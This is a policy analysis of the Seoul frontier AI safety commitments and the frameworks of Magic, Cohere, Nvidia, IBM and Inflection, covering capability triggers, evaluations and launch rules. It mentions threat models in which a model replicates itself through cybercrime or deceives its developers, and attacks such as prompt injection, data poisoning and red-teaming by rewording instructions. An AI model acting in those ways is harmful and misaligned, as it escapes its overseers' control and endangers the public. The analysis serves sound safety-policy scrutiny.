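# The safety frameworks of Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, IBM and Inflection

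## What the companies promised at Seoul and what they published

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their day. Sixteen companies made them in May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted, and four more joined in February 2025. The central promise was to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the company finds, tests for and limits severe risks.

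Signatories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build the strongest models. For five others, this is at most a secondary activity. Nvidia makes chips, Cohere and IBM sell AI to businesses, Magic is a start-up that works on coding models, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. All five made the same promises as OpenAI, in the same words. It is less clear what those promises require of companies in their position, and the five have given very different answers.

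### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023, and a company published the first that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them part by part. They differ a good deal, but most consist of conditional promises: if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will take certain precautions before going further.

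A company starts by identifying a threat, a plausible way its model could lead to severe harm. The twelve policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the whole field. Some also cover models that copy themselves across servers and earn the money to keep running, models that help someone manipulate people on a large scale, and models that deceive their developers.

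Next the company works out how capable a model would have to be to make the threat real. It states this level as a capability threshold, at which it will require stronger protections. Anthropic, for instance, set one at the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold is based on ability so that a model can cross it before anyone has misused the model.

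Companies run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For biology, these can be written questions, on which testers compare the model's answers with those of experts, or uplift trials, in which testers measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. These tests can easily underestimate a model that refuses to discuss pathogens, because it will score badly but may still hold knowledge that someone could extract by getting around the refusals. Seven of the twelve companies therefore promise to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it. Companies typically test before release, but also during training and again afterwards.

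When a model approaches or crosses the threshold, the company adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. It also has to protect the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

A complete framework commits a company to halt if it discovers a dangerous ability before the matching safeguards are ready. OpenAI, for example, will not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

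A company needs evaluations to learn whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and without a commitment to halt, it can continue even if the model has. Yet METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies (Cohere's and Nvidia's are among the three without them), conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

The Seoul commitments have no legal force, but lawmakers and regulators have since adopted the same approach. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to set measurable tiers of risk.

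### What the signatories agreed to

AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, holds the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The text is short, with a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, and a few definitions. In the preamble, the companies promise to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly". They agree to show this by publishing a framework "focused on severe risks" in time for the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

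Most of the substance is in the first five paragraphs. The companies agree to assess a model's risks across its life, before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agree to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, to give specific examples, and to monitor how close their models come to them. They also agree to set out how they will choose safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, and what they will do if a model exceeds one. In the document's strongest promise, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold. They also agree to keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments.

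Companies that signed the Seoul commitments may define their risk thresholds not only by what a model can do, but also by estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting where the model will run, or other relevant factors. The main condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. This flexibility matters for Cohere and Nvidia, since both rate risk partly by where and how a customer will use the product.

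On accountability, signatories agree to maintain internal governance and to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out their other commitments. On transparency, they agree to report publicly on what they have done, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, such as their home governments. They also agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that involves no outsiders could comply by saying so.

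Besides the eight paragraphs, the companies affirm a list of current good practices. These include red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and publishing what a model can and cannot do. A company can do all of this without setting a threshold, and much of what Cohere, IBM and Nvidia later published describes practices of this kind.

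The commitments include no means of enforcement. Each company sets its own thresholds, with government input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Signatories may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, reported that some experts were uneasy that the commitments were not binding. The Paris summit was the deadline, but Wilhelm also reported that the rhetoric there was more about the benefits of AI than its risks, which made the summit a poor occasion for holding companies to that deadline.

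### The limit to frontier models

In a closing note, the signatories agreed that the commitments' references to AI models or systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only". They defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The definition doesn't specify an amount of computing power, a benchmark score or a date.

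Taken literally, the definition's threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model. A model that matched the best in May 2024 stopped qualifying once better models came out, although its abilities had not changed. A company that stays a year behind might never have a frontier model, and so never have anything to assess under the commitments, however capable its models became. Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) narrows the definition further by dropping the word "match", so that only a model that exceeds the most advanced ones in existence counts.

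On balance, the text of the Seoul commitments seems to favour every signatory publishing a framework, including those with no frontier model. The signatories accepted a publication date and wrote in no exemption for companies that lacked such a model by then. A threshold is also most useful when a company sets it before its models reach it. One can argue that a company with no frontier models need not publish a framework, since the framework is supposed to demonstrate that the company builds them responsibly. Cohere and IBM each published something around the deadline and linked it to Seoul.

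### The signatories

The sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The British government published the commitments as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and added more names to the page on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

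Nvidia is by far the most important of the five firms to the industry, because it sells the specialised chips on which most large AI models are trained and run. It also releases its own open models. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists families for language (Nemotron), robotics, self-driving cars and biology, though Simkin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the company had no frontier models under development.

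Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models called Command and a workplace assistant called North. It trains its own general-purpose models, which are not among the strongest currently available. Cohere (2025) stresses security and the option of private deployment, where customers run a model on computers they control and Cohere sees none of their data. According to Deutscher (2026), Cohere's revenue reached $240 million in 2025, and its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha, a reported $20 billion deal, awaits regulatory approval.

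Eric Steinberger founded Magic in 2022 to automate software engineering on the way to artificial general intelligence, and he believes the company must train its own large models, according to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. Magic therefore aims to build frontier models, but in its policy it described frontier coding models as something it had yet to deploy.

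IBM sells AI software and services to governments and companies in fields such as finance, telecommunications and health care. Its Granite language models are business tools and are far less capable than frontier models.

Inflection trained large models for its chatbot, Pi, until March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. It now sells AI to businesses and no longer competes to build the most advanced models.

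### What each firm published

| Firm | Document | Date | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | One web page |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Early 2025; current text applies from August 2025 | 15 pages |
| IBM | Trustworthy AI at scale (newsroom post) | 7 February 2025 | 900 words |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, version 1.0 | 11 February 2025 | 19 pages |
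| Inflection | None on METR's list in December 2025 | – | – |

Magic wrote its policy about seven months before it signed the commitments, so the Paris deadline cannot have prompted it. IBM posted its statement on the day Britain added the four new signatories, and Cohere followed in the week of the Paris summit. Nvidia's first version is harder to date, but METR (2025) listed it among the published policies in March of that year.

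IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes governance the company already had, which it said "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". METR did not accept this as a safety framework. Its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Magic, Cohere and Nvidia among the twelve companies with a policy and Inflection among six that have published none. IBM appears in a separate note as a company that summarised its existing practices.

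By July 2026 the leading developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), though its reviewers found that some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. The five companies covered here have changed theirs less. In December 2026 Cohere (2025) still described its February 2025 text as the first published version. By July 2026 IBM had gathered its principles into a "Responsible Technology and Governance Framework", which contains no thresholds for severe risk. Nvidia revised its document in 2025. At the start of December 2026, Hintze reported in *KI-Agenten auf Speed* that Nvidia plans to release Model Risk Bench, a framework for assessing AI risks, in the middle of that month, ahead of its next generation of Nemotron models in early 2027.

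## Magic: start testing for severe risks when coding ability passes a set score

Of the five companies, only Magic has published capability thresholds. Its AGI Readiness Policy of July 2024 lists four dangerous abilities and describes a level of each at which Magic would need strong protections. Magic promised to start testing for these abilities once one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming.

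Magic looked to coding for the first sign that its models had reached the frontier because it optimises them for code and, according to Sequoia Capital, wants to automate AI research as well as software engineering. Full testing is also expensive for a small firm. It requires specialists in biology and computer security, who would mostly confirm that a weak model is not capable. Magic therefore put off full testing until the results of a cheap, automatic coding test justified the expense.

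METR found a similar arrangement at G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, which also starts with inexpensive benchmarks and tests in depth only if these cannot rule out danger. G42 chose benchmarks related to the dangerous ability in question, whereas Magic chose a general coding test. Much of the argument over Magic's policy is about whether such a test can rule out danger.

### The coding trigger

LiveCodeBench collects short, self-contained problems from websites that host programming contests. The model writes a program to solve each problem, and the test software runs the program on inputs with known answers. Magic used pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt. Every problem has a publication date, so testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends, which makes it unlikely that the model has memorised the solutions.

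Magic's policy listed the scores of the best public models in mid-2024, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reproduce:

| Model | LiveCodeBench score | Period the problems came from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.8% | April to June 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) | 43.9% | May 2023 to June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | November 2023 to June 2024 |
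| GPT-4 Turbo (earlier version) | 38.8% | May 2023 to June 2024 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 38.1% | December 2023 to June 2024 |

Magic set its trigger just above the highest of these. It reasoned that a model that codes no better than publicly available models is unlikely to set "a new state-of-the-art in dangerous AI capabilities". The promise takes effect when Magic's models "exceed a threshold of 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench" at the end of a training run.

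The 50% threshold is less exact than it looks because the sentence that sets it doesn't specify which period the test problems should come from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score comes from two months of problems and GPT-4 Turbo's from thirteen. The threshold was only 1.2 points above the best competing model's score, and a different choice of problems could easily change a score by more than that.

Magic added a second trigger based on private benchmarks of its product's software engineering ability. It promised to run the same tests on the best public systems and to treat a significantly better result from its own model as a sign that it may be going beyond existing capabilities. It does not disclose the tests or the thresholds. Reaching the private thresholds "will also trigger" the commitments, so meeting either the public or the private thresholds should be enough. A later passage, on telling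 the board, refers to thresholds on "the public and private benchmarks", which could mean that both are required, but the first reading fits the rest of the text better.

Once a model passes the line, several things have to happen:

1. The engineering team, which runs the coding tests, immediately tells the company's leadership and its board of directors.
2. Magic writes a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards into its policy. It must do this "prior to substantial further model development, or publicly deploying such models".
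3. Magic starts running the evaluations, and the results determine whether it needs tighter security and safeguards.
4. If adequate evaluations do not exist yet, "we will halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready".

The promise to halt is the firmest in the policy because it depends mostly on the model's score and whether the tests exist, which are both easy to establish. The policy still leaves some room for judgement because Magic did not define "substantial" development or "adequate" evaluations.

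Under a separate clause, Magic will take protective measures if evaluations find that the risk from any of the four threats passes a "red-line". In the worst case, these measures include delaying or pausing development until Magic has mitigated or contained the dangerous ability. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, object that Magic gave no standard for sufficient mitigation and no procedure for withdrawing a model it had already released.

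METR credits Magic with conditions for halting development but not deployment. That seems too strict, because Magic ruled out public deployment until it had completed the second step above, and it required safeguards before wide release if the evaluations found a dangerous ability. METR's November 2024 edition, which mentioned Magic only in a footnote, described the policy as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models before evaluating them for dangerous capabilities.

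### The four threats

Magic called its capability levels "illustrative", and expected to replace them with detailed evaluations that experts would help to design.

The level for cyberoffence is the most specific. Magic described a model that cuts at least tenfold the cost to a malicious expert of finding new zero-days (software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them) or of breaking critical infrastructure. It also described access to previously inaccessible classified information from a major government. Its last example is a talented but malicious computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of compute, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Magic did not specify whether one of these is enough to reach the level.

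A model reaches the level for AI research and development if it dramatically speeds up the growth of "effective compute" or can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles it. Magic worried that such a model could help spread or strengthen other dangerous abilities.

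The third threat is autonomous replication and adaptation. A model reaches this level if, when someone gives it its own weights and prompts it to do so, it could keep itself running through cybercrime and spend the proceeds on any number of copies of itself. Because the model is prompted, the test measures ability, and a model could reach this level without any tendency to try it unasked.

Magic also included biological weapons, but qualified this with the word "potentially". A model reaches the level for this risk if its help would let a malicious non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or let an expert synthesise a new biological threat.

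Stelling and colleagues credit Magic with covering several major risks but note that it omits chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and large-scale manipulation, without explaining why. The omissions are understandable for a coding company, but it is hard to see why such a company would include biological risks and not chemical ones.

Magic's AI research threshold describes what the company is trying to build, whereas most companies' capability thresholds mark an unwelcome side effect of making models more useful. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from September, Magic gives its goal as the best model for "coding and autonomous AI R&D". If it succeeds, its model will be able to do the work of machine learning researchers and will therefore have crossed the threshold. Magic could respect the threshold only by having the safeguards ready first or by holding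 back the model it was founded to make.

### Security, safeguards and oversight

Magic gave priority to protecting its weights, since its other safeguards depend on keeping them secure. It promised two measures based on recommendations from RAND, an American research institute. It would harden security so that its weights and code become extremely difficult to steal for non-state attackers and "eventually" for states. It would also divide up access inside the company, with strong controls on who can reach the training systems, code and weights.

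Magic has to adopt these measures only when it sees evidence that a model is proficient at one of the four threats. But a thief can steal a model as soon as its weights exist. Since Magic promised to start the evaluations only after a training run has ended and a model has passed the coding trigger, the company's existing security would have to protect the first dangerous model for some time. Magic may well have had good security in 2024, but the policy sets no minimum for that period.

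Magic gave two examples of safeguards against misuse. It would train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for cyberattack code, and it might use classifiers (programs that sort text by type) to catch dangerous outputs, including when its own staff use the model. It expected to need other kinds of safeguards too, and promised to publish the full set by the time it finished implementing the policy.

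Magic promised to appoint a staff member to report to the board every quarter on progress with the policy and the models' current coding scores. The board must approve any change to the benchmarks or the 50% threshold, with input from outside advisers on security and AI safety. Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish evaluation results or to tell a government if a model passes the threshold. The policy also has no procedure for the public reporting that Magic agreed to when it later signed the Seoul commitments.

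### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

Magic's trigger is a percentage on a public test, whereas most frameworks require somebody to judge whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker. Anyone with access to the model can repeat Magic's measurement, and the result is hard to dispute. The test is also cheap enough for a small company to run after every training run. Magic derived the 50% line from competitors' scores in 2024, but the line stays fixed when they release better models, unlike the private trigger, which depends on doing better than whatever the public can use at the time.

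To check whether a model has passed the set score, outsiders need either access to the model or a published score. Magic promised to report scores regularly to its directors but not to the public, so outsiders have no guaranteed way to check a model before its release.

Stelling and colleagues' main criticism is that the choice of LiveCodeBench "seems arbitrary", since Magic did not connect it to any account of how harm would occur. The policy does not explain why a model that solves half of these puzzles might help someone break into a power grid while one that solves 45% would not. The 50% threshold does have a rationale, since it marked the limit of what publicly available models could do. Passing it is therefore a reason to expect a new level of coding ability, but only indirectly a reason to expect danger.

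Coding ability is a better proxy for some threats than for others. Finding software flaws and automating machine learning research both involve a lot of programming, so a model that is weak at short coding puzzles is unlikely to be strong at either. Replication requires both coding and the ability to carry out a long plan. Coding is a poor proxy for biological threats, which depend on knowledge of pathogens and laboratory methods that a model learns from different training data. A model trained on biology papers could be dangerous and still fail at competitive programming.

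Using a coding score to trigger biology tests is a less serious problem for Magic than it sounds, because the score only has to start the tests early enough. Magic deliberately favours code and AI research in its training data over subjects such as local news and facts about notable people, so its models should pass a coding test well before they become unusually good at biology. The likely mistake is a false alarm, in which Magic runs a biology evaluation that finds nothing. The same trigger would be much riskier at a company that trains general-purpose or scientific models.

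A more practical difficulty is deciding when to run the test. Developers now train models in at least two stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems. Magic warned in September 2026 that pretrained models are so sensitive to the wording of a prompt that tests of their answers are unreliable. When it used reinforcement learning to train its latest pretrained model on mathematics, the model passed 90% on the 2026 AIME, a well-known competition, after using about 0.2% as much compute as pretraining. A company that tested at the end of pretraining could therefore record a low score for a model that could reach a high one with a little more training.

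Magic's 2024 promise refers to "the end of a training run" without specifying which run. A sensible test would come after reinforcement learning and include a serious effort to get the model's best performance. But METR does not list Magic among the companies that promise to draw out a model's full abilities.

The other large weakness is that Magic postponed so much. In July 2024 it had the trigger, illustrative levels and two examples of safeguards, but it had not yet set out the evaluations, the results that would count as passing a "red-line" or the safeguards for each level. Magic defended this by saying it wanted commitments that "hold true over time" and reflect the latest models rather than speculation. That is a reasonable argument for postponing the details, since a cyberattack test designed in 2024 would have needed replacing by 2026. It is a weaker argument for having no tests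 at all, because tests take time to design and Magic would be designing them under pressure, while development of a promising new model was halted.

### How the 50% line aged

When Magic published its policy, no public model on its list had reached 50% on LiveCodeBench. In June 2026 Microsoft AI (2026) reported 87.7% for MAI-Thinking-1, a model that it ranked among the strongest of similar size. Microsoft used a later release of the problem set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but that does not explain such a large gap. By September 2026 leading models scored near 90%. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, has retired LiveCodeBench as saturated, meaning that the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the best models from good ones.

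The trigger still works despite saturation, because a test that is too easy to rank the leading models can still show whether a model solves half the problems. In July 2024, a model that scored above 50% would have beaten every model on Magic's list, but in 2026 a model could score that high and still be far behind the leaders. The trigger has therefore become stricter relative to the field, and a company that kept to it would now test models for severe risks even when they were nowhere near the frontier.

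That is a fairly safe way for a threshold to fail, but it undermines Magic's reason for choosing the number and so creates pressure to change it. Magic foresaw this and allowed itself to raise the threshold if public evidence emerged that models above it could "freely proliferate" without a significant risk of catastrophe. The condition is demanding because someone would have to show that the spread of such models is safe, not just that many of them exist. No public record shows that Magic's board has raised the threshold or replaced the test.

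### What Magic has done since

A month after the policy, Magic announced in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024) that it had models that can reason over as many as 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at once, along with new funding and a partnership with Google Cloud. The first of these models was LTM-2-mini. The announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, equated 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines of code or 750 novels. The aim was for a model to have a customer's entire codebase in its context while it worked.

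According to the September 2026 update, Magic trained a small model with this long-context design in late 2024, but its attempts at larger versions "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". It went back to basics and trained three more generations in 2026: V3 early in the year, V4 in July and V5 in September. Magic calculates that V5's training method is about 500 times as compute-efficient as the late-2024 version, with most of the gain coming from V4 and V5.

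Magic's results are strong for a company of its size. Magic compared models before reinforcement learning by measuring how well they predicted unseen text, including private code. One V5 model matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, and cost roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, did better than every open model Magic tested.

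After its short reinforcement learning run, the larger model solved 72% of a private set of 400 competition mathematics problems. On the same problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, Claude 5.1 scored 98%, Kimi K3 scored 75% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 65%. That puts Magic level with good open-weight models and well behind the leaders.

The update gives no LiveCodeBench score and no results from dangerous-capability evaluations, so it is not publicly known whether V5 has passed the trigger. It very probably could, because it predicts unseen code better than leading open models, and other models with similar mathematics scores do far better than 50% on LiveCodeBench. MAI-Thinking-1, for instance, scored 97% on the 2025 AIME and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench. The main doubt is that Magic has described reinforcement learning only on mathematics, and a model without similar training in programming might do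 worse.

If V5 has passed 50%, Magic should have completed its evaluations and its full policy before any substantial further development. But in the update, Magic announces plenty of further development, including longer reinforcement learning for agents and more work on pretraining. Magic may have done the evaluations privately, which the policy permits. It may not have run LiveCodeBench on a model after reinforcement learning, or it may have stopped treating the 2024 trigger as binding. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, though a published LiveCodeBench score would resolve much of the uncertainty.

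In a footnote to the update, Magic says it plans to release a new version of the policy covering "deployment gates", safety requirements during reinforcement learning and its approach to alignment research. The reinforcement learning requirements would address a gap in the 2024 text, which left rules for the training period to a later edition. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of the new version, the promised evaluations or the full list of safeguards.

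There was also no sign that Magic had released a V5 model. In its September update, the company says it looks forward to a release, so its promise to evaluate before public deployment probably does not apply yet. Its promise about further development is more pressing. Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models, and it now trains them cheaply enough to make large gains within months. In 2024 it could reasonably put off the expense of full testing, but its own results make that delay much harder to defend now.

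## Cohere: manage the risks that businesses face today

Cohere's Secure AI Frontier Model Framework of February 2025 deals mainly with discrimination, insecure code, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. Cohere chose not to build it around the severe risks that Magic put off testing for until its models passed a coding test. In the announcement, Cohere wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and wanted to address the practical problems that businesses and governments have with AI today.

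### Why a business supplier would start here

The harm a model can do depends on who uses it, what data it can reach and who monitors its use. Suppose a bank's developers and anonymous members of the public use the same model to write code. The developers sign in under their own names, their employer can see what they do, and they would probably lose their jobs if they asked for malware. A more likely problem at the bank is that the model writes insecure code, nobody notices, and the flaw exposes the accounts of a million customers. Some of the anonymous users will want malware, and they have no employer to stop them.

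Cohere sells mostly to organisations such as banks. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, writes in the essay *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (September 2026) that Cohere's systems run inside banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure can hurt people far beyond the user. The Canadian government signed a memorandum with the company in August 2025, partly to build AI services for government use, according to the government's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025).

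Such customers would get little help from a framework about pandemics and self-replicating models. An HR department needs to know whether the model describes job applicants differently depending on their race, and a hospital needs to know whether an outsider could trick the model into revealing patient records. Researchers have already observed problems like these, so Cohere can test for them and check whether its fixes work.

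Cohere's framework gives a good account of what the company owes its customers. It is less convincing as a response to the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks, because many of the people those risks could harm have no contract with Cohere.

### How Cohere rates a risk

Cohere starts with what language models do well and where they go wrong. It separates malicious use, such as a request for help with cybercrime, from harmful output in ordinary use, such as a false statement that damages someone. It also looks for weaknesses in the systems around the model, drawing on public catalogues of known attacks and its own study of how customers use its products. The attacks include data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model will read).

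Cohere then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in the setting where a customer uses the model. The framework has four examples:

| Harm | Example | Intent | Likelihood in a business | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising résumés for managers who are hiring | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for developers who manage company data | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
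| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking for code that could spread malware | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates both malicious uses as unlikely because businesses typically control how staff may use company systems. It rates discrimination as likely because a large body of research documents it.

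The ratings explain Cohere's priorities, but Cohere calls them illustrative and gives no rule for combining likelihood with severity. A harm that is a hundred times rarer than another but a thousand times worse does ten times as much expected damage. Readers can't tell whether malware should rank above or below insecure code, because the ratings are only words such as "low" and "very high".

Workplace controls also fail sometimes. A disgruntled employee may be authorized to use the model, and a criminal can steal an employee's login. Within its own company, Cohere lists insider threats among the dangers and restricts access to unreleased weights more tightly than anything else. Cohere is probably right that few people will try to write malware at a bank, but that judgement relies on the customer's controls, which Cohere often cannot see.

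The framework says that these ratings apply only to businesses, and that the same models would have "a different risk profile" in a consumer chatbot. It doesn't include a profile for consumer use.

### Safeguards and tests

Cohere protects its models with several layers of security, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces others. Staff need more than one proof of identity to sign in, and they get access to sensitive systems only when they need it. Cohere pays outsiders who find security flaws. Before a significant release, independent testers try to break into the model and the software container in which customers receive it.

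Cohere aims to prevent harmful output in the languages its customers use, make its models obey the limits a customer sets, and avoid needless refusals. It treats needless refusals as a possible harm too. For example, a model that often refused to summarise résumés in languages other than English would put the applicants who wrote them at a disadvantage.

Customers set limits on the model's responses through a feature called Safety Modes. In "contextual" mode the model can discuss sensitive subjects, so a newspaper or a school could ask it about violent events in history. In "strict" mode, which suits a company that gives the model to a large workforce, it should avoid violence, explicit content and profanity. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its main 2025 model, explains that the modes work through a preamble, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's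 request. Cohere tests each mode with prompts that the model should answer and prompts that it should refuse.

A preamble works well for a customer who wants the limits to hold, but someone who runs the model independently can delete it. Cohere therefore also trains its models in "core" safety behaviour, which should hold without a preamble and covers five areas: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation and sexual content. These areas do not include help with biological or chemical weapons, or malware, which is one of the framework's four examples of harm.

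Cohere's staff do red-teaming, sometimes with outsiders such as the American standards agency NIST or the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. In one exercise, testers reworded safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them. Cohere used the results to build a test that it ran on later models.

The published testing is good on the harm that Cohere rates as most likely. For *Command A*, researchers changed the race or gender of the applicants in a set of résumés and had the model summarise each person's suitability for a job. They generated every summary five times and looked for meaningful differences, including in how favourably the text portrayed the applicant. Command A showed no bias by gender and failed about 1% of the checks for race, while a much smaller Cohere model failed about 4%. The experiment covered only the summaries, and *Command A* points out that a hiring system's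 fairness depends mostly on an earlier stage, when software selects which résumés to consider.

### The "bright line" for launching a model

When a model is nearly ready, Cohere's modelling team runs a final evaluation of its performance and safety. Cohere considers the model safe to launch if the tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions", and it calls this its "bright line".

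The rule stops Cohere from giving up safety to get a better product. It also reassures customers, since a bank that has approved one version can expect the next to be no less safe. Cohere can apply the rule without deciding how much bias or abuse is acceptable.

But a rule that only compares a model with its predecessor demands very little if the predecessor was poor. *Command A* includes a test in which researchers tried to draw harmful content out of models that had no preamble. These are the percentages of responses that were safe:

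| Type of content | Command R+ Refresh (Cohere's previous model) | Command A | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 47.3 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 45.9 | 87.5 | 98.5 |
| Misinformation | 42.3 | 67.9 | 76.9 |
| Self-harm | 21.9 | 61.2 | 90.4 |
| Sexual content | 5.1 | 63.1 | 94.4 |

Command A was a great improvement and passed easily on these measures, but a model that gave safe responses to only 46% of the prompts about child sexual exploitation would also have passed.

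Cohere also doesn't define a "significant" regression. On a public test of needless refusals, Command A refused 1.1% of harmless prompts, down from 4.8% for its predecessor. On Cohere's internal test it did worse, at 7.1% against 5.3%, even though Cohere had built that test by looking for prompts that the older model got wrong. Cohere launched Command A anyway. That may well have been sensible, but it shows that applying the "bright line" requires someone to weigh one result against another. Small declines could also add up over several releases if Cohere compares each model only with the one before.

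A more serious problem is that the rule doesn't account for how useful a model's harmful answers are. Suppose testers send 1,000 malicious programming requests to an old model and to its successor. Each model refuses 950 and accepts 50, a failure rate of 5%. The old model succeeds at 3% of the tasks it accepts, which gives the attacker one or two working programs. The new model succeeds at 25% and produces about twelve. The new model passes because its safety score is unchanged, although it gives the attacker roughly eight times as many working programs. To keep that number the same, Cohere would have to cut the failure rate from 5% to 0.6%.

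Capability can change this much between versions. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that Command A Reasoning scored 3% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of difficult tasks at a computer's command line, while Command A+ scored 25%. Malicious tasks may be easier or harder than those in the test, but a model that improves so much at ordinary computer work is likely to improve at some harmful work too.

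In one respect, the rule favours more dangerous models. It covers performance as well as safety, so if Cohere removed knowledge of hacking from a model and its coding scores fell, the change could count as a regression.

Cohere could try to repair the rule by adding a dangerous-capability evaluation and treating a higher score as a regression. Almost every new model would then fail, because general improvements tend to raise dangerous abilities too. Cohere would therefore need to set a capability threshold, by deciding how much of an increase it could accept and when it would need stronger safeguards.

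### Who makes the decision

Under Cohere's framework, the chief executive delegates to the Chief Scientist the "final authority" to decide whether a product is safe, secure and ready for customers. Customers can run their own further tests before they use the model.

It is no longer clear who holds this authority. BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs* reported several changes among Cohere's leaders in 2025. Phil Blunsom, whom it called the former chief scientist, became chief technology officer, and the article named no new chief scientist. Joelle Pineau, who previously headed a large AI research laboratory at Meta, joined as chief AI officer to direct both research and product development. She still had that title in May 2026, when AFP interviewed her for *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026).

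Pineau seems most likely to make the decision now, since her job covers both research and products. But Blunsom may have kept the authority when he changed jobs, or it may have returned to Gomez, the chief executive, who had delegated it. Cohere could clarify this by changing one job title in the framework.

Under Cohere's framework, a senior executive responsible for building the models also judges whether they are safe enough to sell. Stelling and colleagues credit the Chief Scientist with partly filling the role of a risk officer, but they found no procedure for escalating an incident. The framework also gives the board no part in launch decisions, whereas Magic's policy at least keeps its board informed.

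### Why Cohere set no thresholds for catastrophic risk

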